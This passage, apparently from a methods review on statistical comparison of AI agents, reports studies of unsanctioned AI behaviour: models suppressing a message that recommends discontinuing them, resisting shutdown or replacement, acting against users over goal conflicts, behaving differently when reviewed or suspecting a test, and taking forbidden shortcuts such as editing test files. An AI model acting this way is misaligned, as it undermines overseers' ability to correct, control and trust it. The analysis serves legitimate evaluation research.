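The detailed results are slightly weaker than that. They cover nine models, each prompted to three levels of ultracrepidarianism, for 27 cases in total. Capability ratings alone gave an average AUROC of about 0.67. Adding the ultracrepidarianism rating improved the prediction in 18 cases and raised the average AUROC across all 27 by 0.016. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the AUROC fell slightly at two levels and rose by 0.038 at the third. All 27 cases used a prompt to set the propensity, so this test doesn't show how much a model's default propensity would add to the prediction.

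A second test used twelve models and six existing benchmarks, including the LSAT and SAT exams. The benchmarks were not designed around a propensity, and the models were not prompted to show particular levels of one.

| Questions held out for testing | Average gain in AUROC | p-value | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some questions from every benchmark | 0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| One whole benchmark at a time | 0.019 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

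Propensity ratings barely improved the forest's predictions when it had been trained on questions from the same benchmark, but they helped on a benchmark that was not in its training data. The second result is more useful for predicting behaviour in a new setting. However, it is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the significance test treats the twelve models as independent evidence even though all of them were evaluated on the same six benchmarks.

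In both tests, the forest received ratings of the questions, not the models' estimated propensities. The gain therefore shows that a question's propensity demands contain information beyond its capability demands, but it does not directly show that a propensity measured on one test predicts behaviour on another. The questions were also short, and the researchers expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks.

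### Changing the environment instead of comparing rates

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, examines unsanctioned behaviour, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. It covers 628,653 runs across 23 models and 11 environments.

In each environment, the researchers varied up to twelve factors at random and independently of one another. Six were strategic, meaning that they affect whether the behaviour would serve a goal:

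- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the AI faces a threat, such as replacement
- whether someone will review its actions
- whether the behaviour would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned actions, instructions about acting independently, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag in which the model writes its reasoning.

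Their logistic regression has a separate baseline for each combination of model and environment, to which it adds the effects of the twelve factors. The baseline absorbs everything that makes a model's rate high or low in that environment, whether ability or willingness. The factor effects measure how the model responds when a factor changes.

Järviniemi and colleagues chose to study these relative effects because absolute rates are hard to interpret. At first they saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they modified the environments until it appeared, and the rates partly depend on how much they changed. A rate can also have several explanations. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown might be indifferent to survival or reluctant to interfere with any process that humans have set up. Comparing its behaviour with and without a threat helps to distinguish these explanations.

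Ability can also distort the rates. In one environment, the agent had to review records of other agents' work and stop a deployment if it found cheating. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment in 99.8% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none of 313. Many models often didn't read all the records, so this gap can't count as a difference in willingness.

The researchers measured effects by how much they multiply the odds. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54%, also four percentage points, multiplies them by only 1.2. The regression was Bayesian, so it started with a prior range of plausible values for each effect and updated that range with the data. The priors matter when a behaviour is rare. For example, GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in ten of the eleven environments, so the estimates of its sensitivity come almost entirely from one environment and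 the priors.

Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned actions and instructions about independence had the largest effects. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model in an environment, it increased the behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the behaviour would achieve anything had a small effect, although the models may have missed the hints about whether it would. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the variation the regression explained.

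### Does sensitivity grow with capability?

Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four capability groups, mainly using METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI models can complete. The share of behaviour that strategic factors explained did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflict.

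This trend depends heavily on one environment, in which a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Not sending it counts as unsanctioned behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification before sending anything, which could be sensible caution. When the researchers left out this environment and three others where the behaviour could be harmless, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the two most capable groups. We therefore regard the trend as weak evidence that capable models are more willing to act against people over a conflict of goals.

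The groups also differ by developer, so a difference between developers could look like an effect of capability. All three Llama models are in the lowest group, all three Gemini models are in the second, and four of the six models in the third are Claude models. Test recognition is another complication, because Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least a suspicion that it was being tested in 30% of the transcripts checked.

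### When a joint model is worth fitting

Joint models are most useful when the data are uneven. If AI models attempted different scenarios in different harnesses, a simple average can't easily compare them, but a regression can use all the runs and carry the uncertainty through to the result. It can also limit the influence of a few noisy results. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simulated example with two AI models and three sets of questions, one of them small. A simple resampling interval for the difference between the two ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points, so it included zero and missed a real difference. A hierarchical model reduces the noise from the small set by using prior information about performance on the tasks, which helps only if that information is reasonable.

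The main assumption is that effects add up on the log-odds scale. To test how well their regression fitted, Järviniemi and colleagues ran selected set-ups 30 times each and estimated how much of the variation was chance. A version of the regression with extra details of each environment explained about half of the remaining variation on average. The twelve factors alone often explained much less. The researchers also assumed that a factor has the same effect in every environment. They describe a better model, in which each language model has its own sensitivity to a factor and that sensitivity varies between environments, but they had too few environments to fit it.

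For two agents such as A and B, the paired comparison and matched conditions described earlier need fewer assumptions than a mixed model and are easier to check. With dozens of agents, a mixed model is worth the extra work, and researchers can compare its results with the simple rates to see whether the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. But no regression can separate inability from restraint if the agents were always free to choose.

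## What should a report of a behavioural difference contain?

A report of a gap between agents A and B has to give more than two percentages. It needs enough detail for readers to check whether the gap is due to chance, inability or general capability, or at least to see which of these they can't check. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide to testing computer systems, ties its advice to the objections that reviewers raise. The table takes a similar approach to behavioural differences.

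| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of the runs | Treating two models with the same name as one |
| Harness, prompts, tools, limits and sampling settings | Attributing an effect of the set-up to the model |
| What each seed controlled | Mistaking new attempts for new scenarios or new training |
| Number of scenarios, and of runs per model, scenario and condition | Mistaking many runs of a few scenarios for broad evidence |
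| Failed and excluded runs, by model and reason | Creating a gap by dropping more of one agent's runs |
| Results for each scenario | Generalising from a few unusual scenarios |
| Paired difference with its interval | Mistaking chance for a real difference |
| Results in the capability and propensity conditions | Mistaking inability for restraint |
| Tests in the capability composite, its reliability and the skills it omits | Mistaking an unmeasured skill for a tendency |
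| Number of comparisons, including unpublished ones | Presenting the luckiest of many gaps as a finding |
| Data for individual runs | Leaving readers unable to correct the other errors |

### Models, harnesses and seeds

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, ask for the date of the runs as well as the model's name, because providers can change the model behind a name without notice. They began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model and being unable to tell which to cite. The two tests had used different harnesses, and the version label of the official one had since changed. They recommend identifying the software environment by a digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, because the same label can later refer to different software.

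The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 text games with hidden rules that the agents had to discover. GPT-5.6 Sol's average best score was 57.0 in the OpenCode harness and 74.3 in Codex.

Reporting settings in detail can also reveal other explanations for a gap. In *Instrumental Choices*, the study of forbidden shortcuts in office and computing tasks, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues set reasoning effort to medium for the OpenAI models and allowed the Claude models 16,000 tokens of reasoning. They left the other six models, including both Gemini models, at their defaults. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reasoning effort can change how often a model cheats, so these settings may explain part of the gap between Gemini and the rest.

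Papers use the word "seed" for different things. In *SciLENS* (2026), which tests research agents, each of five runs has a new seed that controls how the agent samples its words. In *Learn2Play Bench*, the seed selects the version of the game, and all three trials of a game use the same one. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) uses seeds for training. It retracts a claim from an earlier draft that was based on a result of 0 out of 14. Repeating the training with five seeds gave results from 0.00 to 0.86.

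### Excluded runs and individual scenarios

Suppose 40 of agent A's 100 runs crash before A reaches the test files, and A edits the tests in 6 of the other 60. This means A edits the tests in 6% of all runs but 10% of completed runs. Either figure may be useful, but readers need the number of crashes to interpret it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues show how to report such decisions. Their automatic scorer found 84 shortcuts in 1,680 runs. They added two by Kimi K2.6 that the scorer had marked invalid because of faults in the environment, for a total of 86. A later audit by three language models supported 83 of these. The paper gives all three counts, so readers can confirm that the overall rate is about 5% with any of them.

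The study's results by task show how much the gap between the Gemini models and the other eight depends on a few tasks. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts. The Gemini models had the higher rate on every task, so the direction of the gap doesn't depend on any single one. Its size does, because leaving out one task at a time changed the gap from 14.8 points to between 10.1 and 17.0.

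### Comparisons

A report should give an interval for the difference itself, because readers can't work it out from separate intervals for each agent. *MagTrace* (2026) tests AI systems on finding the magnetic order of 18 materials in the scientific literature. When the full agent was confident, it was right 85% of the time (95% interval 70% to 98%), compared with 76% for a system limited to a single search (59% to 98%). If we treated these results as independent, the interval for the 9-point difference would run from about −15 to 33. Because both systems worked on the same materials, the paper's interval for the difference is much narrower, from −3 to 23, though it still includes zero.

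A report should show results from the capability condition beside those from the propensity condition and count refusals separately. *Instrumental Choices* has no capability condition, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues released their code, so others could add one.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements for the capability composite. Tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). A composite of written exams may meet both requirements and still not measure tool use, so a report should also list the skills its composite leaves out.

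The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Li and colleagues report four measures for 31 combinations of a model with a method or harness, which allows 1,860 pairwise comparisons. If no real differences existed, we would expect about 93 of these to be significant at the 5% level. *SciLENS* corrects for testing on six benchmarks, but its description does not mention a correction for the number of systems compared.

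Data for individual runs allow others to repeat or extend the analysis. The second version of *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds two analyses based entirely on archived results, one of which compares agents before and after scoring errors were corrected. The released software repeats the analysis without calling a model. It will not start if it finds an API key (the password for a model provider's service), so nobody can accidentally generate new runs while reproducing the old ones.

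### An interval for 29 shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 29 of its 168 runs (17.3%). If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 12% to 24%. But they come from only seven tasks, with 24 runs each, and runs of the same task tend to have similar results.

We can allow for this with the design effect described earlier. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between two runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.2, or 5.6. Dividing 168 by 5.6 gives an effective sample of 30 runs, and the interval widens to about 8% to 34%. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed correlation.

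| Assumed correlation within a task | Effective number of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 12% to 24% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 9% to 30% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 8% to 34% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 5% to 44% |

Anyone could replace the assumed correlation of 0.2 with an estimate from the released trajectories. Until then, the overall results suggest that 0.2 is reasonable. If Gemini 3 Flash followed the general pattern, about 25 of its 29 shortcuts would come from three tasks and one from each of the other four, giving a correlation of about 0.15. If all 29 were spread evenly over three tasks, the correlation would be about 0.28. With only seven tasks, even the widened interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

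Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues treat the runs as independent in their intervals for individual models. For the gap between the Gemini models and the others, they use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data and recalculates the result. They draw whole tasks and get an interval from 5.2 to 26.6 points, whereas treating every run as independent would give about 10.7 to 18.9. Even the bootstrap interval may be too narrow, because *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites experiments in which bootstrap tests on fewer than ten runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

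### What different results allow us to conclude

The next table lists five patterns of results. "Stable" means that the difference recurs in fresh runs and its interval excludes zero.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The interval includes zero and extends beyond the largest difference that would not matter | Not resolved | Whether the agents differ |
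| The difference is stable, but one agent rarely succeeds when told to perform the behaviour, despite trying | Stable but due to inability | How that agent would behave if it were able |
| The difference is stable, both agents can perform the behaviour, and the gap is about what their capability scores predict | Stable and in line with general capability | Whether capability causes the difference |
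| The difference is stable, both agents can perform the behaviour, and the part not predicted from capability recurs in separate runs | Stable with a repeatable remainder | What causes the remainder, and whether the composite missed a relevant skill |
| The whole interval lies within a margin chosen in advance | Equal within the stated margin | Whether a smaller difference exists |

A single comparison can fit more than one row. In the earlier example, A edited the tests less often than B when free to choose, but also succeeded far less often when told to edit them. If the gap were stable and A had tried whenever told to, we could attribute the gap to inability, but we still wouldn't know whether A or B tries more often when free to choose.

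The results of *Instrumental Choices* don't fully match any of the rows. The study had no capability condition and did not adjust for general capability, and its follow-up experiment reran only the Gemini models. We can conclude only that the Gemini models took these shortcuts more often in these runs.

### Equivalence testing

A non-significant result does not show that two agents are equal. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as a margin M, and we conclude that the agents are equal within M only if the data rule out a difference that large.

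The usual method uses two tests. One checks whether B's rate could exceed A's by M or more, and the other whether A's could exceed B's by M or more. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, both tests are significant at the 5% level when

d − 1.645 × SE > −M and d + 1.645 × SE < M

The 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −M and M. A 90% interval is enough because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equality is still at most 5%.

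In the earlier case of 60 scenarios with five runs each, the standard error was 3.7 points. If the observed difference were 1 point, the 90% interval would run from about −5 to 7, so we could call the agents equal within 10 points but not within 5. For an 80% chance of showing equality within 5 points, we would need about 275 scenarios if the agents were truly equal, and about 550 if their true difference were 2 points.

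Researchers should choose the margin in advance, just as they choose the target difference in a power calculation. For rare behaviours, a margin in percentage points can be misleading. Rates of 0.1% and 2% are within 2 points of each other, but the second is 20 times the first.

A report also needs a different method when neither agent has any recorded cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each took the shortcut in none of their 168 runs in *Instrumental Choices*. Their difference is zero on every task, so the paired formula gives a standard error of zero, as if we knew their rates were exactly equal. We can instead use the highest plausible rate for an agent with no cases as an upper limit on the difference, because the gap between two rates can't exceed the higher one. This limit is about 1.8% if the runs are independent, 10% if we again assume a correlation of 0.2 within tasks, and 35% if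 the behaviour depends entirely on the task. We could therefore claim equality within 5 percentage points only if the runs were close to independent.

### Reporting in recent benchmarks

Li and colleagues run three trials per game and clearly explain the standard deviation they report for each score. It describes how much the score would vary if they ran each game once. They point out that it is not a standard error or a confidence interval for the average of the three trials, and that three trials give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. They calculate the variation within each game before combining games, whereas *MagTrace* groups its repeats arbitrarily into totals and warns that the resulting standard deviation is only a rough guide.

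Dividing Li and colleagues' standard deviations by √3 gives approximate standard errors. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average best score of 80.1 (standard deviation 2.7) and GPT-6 Astra had 76.2 (standard deviation 5.5). The gap of 3.9 points has a standard error of about 3.5, so it could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17.3 points from changing harness, which is about 5.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

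The paper also says that the model with the highest score is not necessarily the one that improves most with experience. Opus 5.5 had the highest score, but it improved by 23.0 ± 3.9 points from the early to the late attempts at a game, while Qwen 3.8 Max improved by 25.2 ± 4.5. The difference of 2.2 points is about 0.6 standard errors, so the data don't show which of the two improves more.

These calculations apply only to the 20 game versions in the test. Each game can generate other versions from new seeds, and the trials do not show how much the models' scores would change on those versions.

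Other recent benchmarks vary widely in how they report uncertainty. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on analysing biological data, averages three runs of each problem and calculates an interval from those averages. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which aims to make agent benchmarks harder and more varied, gives no error bars, citing the cost of additional runs. *FlyAOC* (2026), which tests agents on organising knowledge about fruit-fly genes, calculates intervals from differences between genes and states that these intervals do not cover variation between repeated runs.

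| Benchmark | Repetition | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|
| *SpatialBench* | Three runs per problem | 95% intervals based on variation between problems |
| *A Matter of TASTE* | Single runs in some experiments | None |
| *FlyAOC* | Fixed set of runs | Intervals based on variation between genes |
| *SciLENS* | Five runs | Standard deviations and paired tests |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Three runs per task and variant | Intervals for models and for the gap between groups |
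| Li and colleagues | Three trials per game | Standard deviations between trials |

Six benchmarks are too few to tell whether practice improved between 2025 and 2026. The only one from 2025, *SpatialBench*, reports more than some of those from 2026.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest relevant review, suggests that reporting uncertainty used to be uncommon. It covers 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rate for agent benchmarks alone may differ.

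Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked specifically at agents, but on a much smaller scale. They scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and failures. Eight well-known agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on simpler benchmarks. None of the eight gave a digest of the software environment, and only two of all twelve papers fully described the model settings. One person did all the scoring, and some decisions were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper scored zero for its harness, although it tested models without an agent harness. They also didn't score repeated runs or intervals separately.

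No review seems to count how many agent papers report either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* says that most papers report a score from a single run per task, but gives no figure. *FlyAOC* names five influential benchmarks that published scores without formal intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld.

Cost does not always justify omitting this information. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that reproducing their 1,680 runs would cost about $300, or roughly 18 cents per run. When more runs are too expensive, researchers can still calculate an interval from the variation between scenarios, as *FlyAOC* did from its existing runs.
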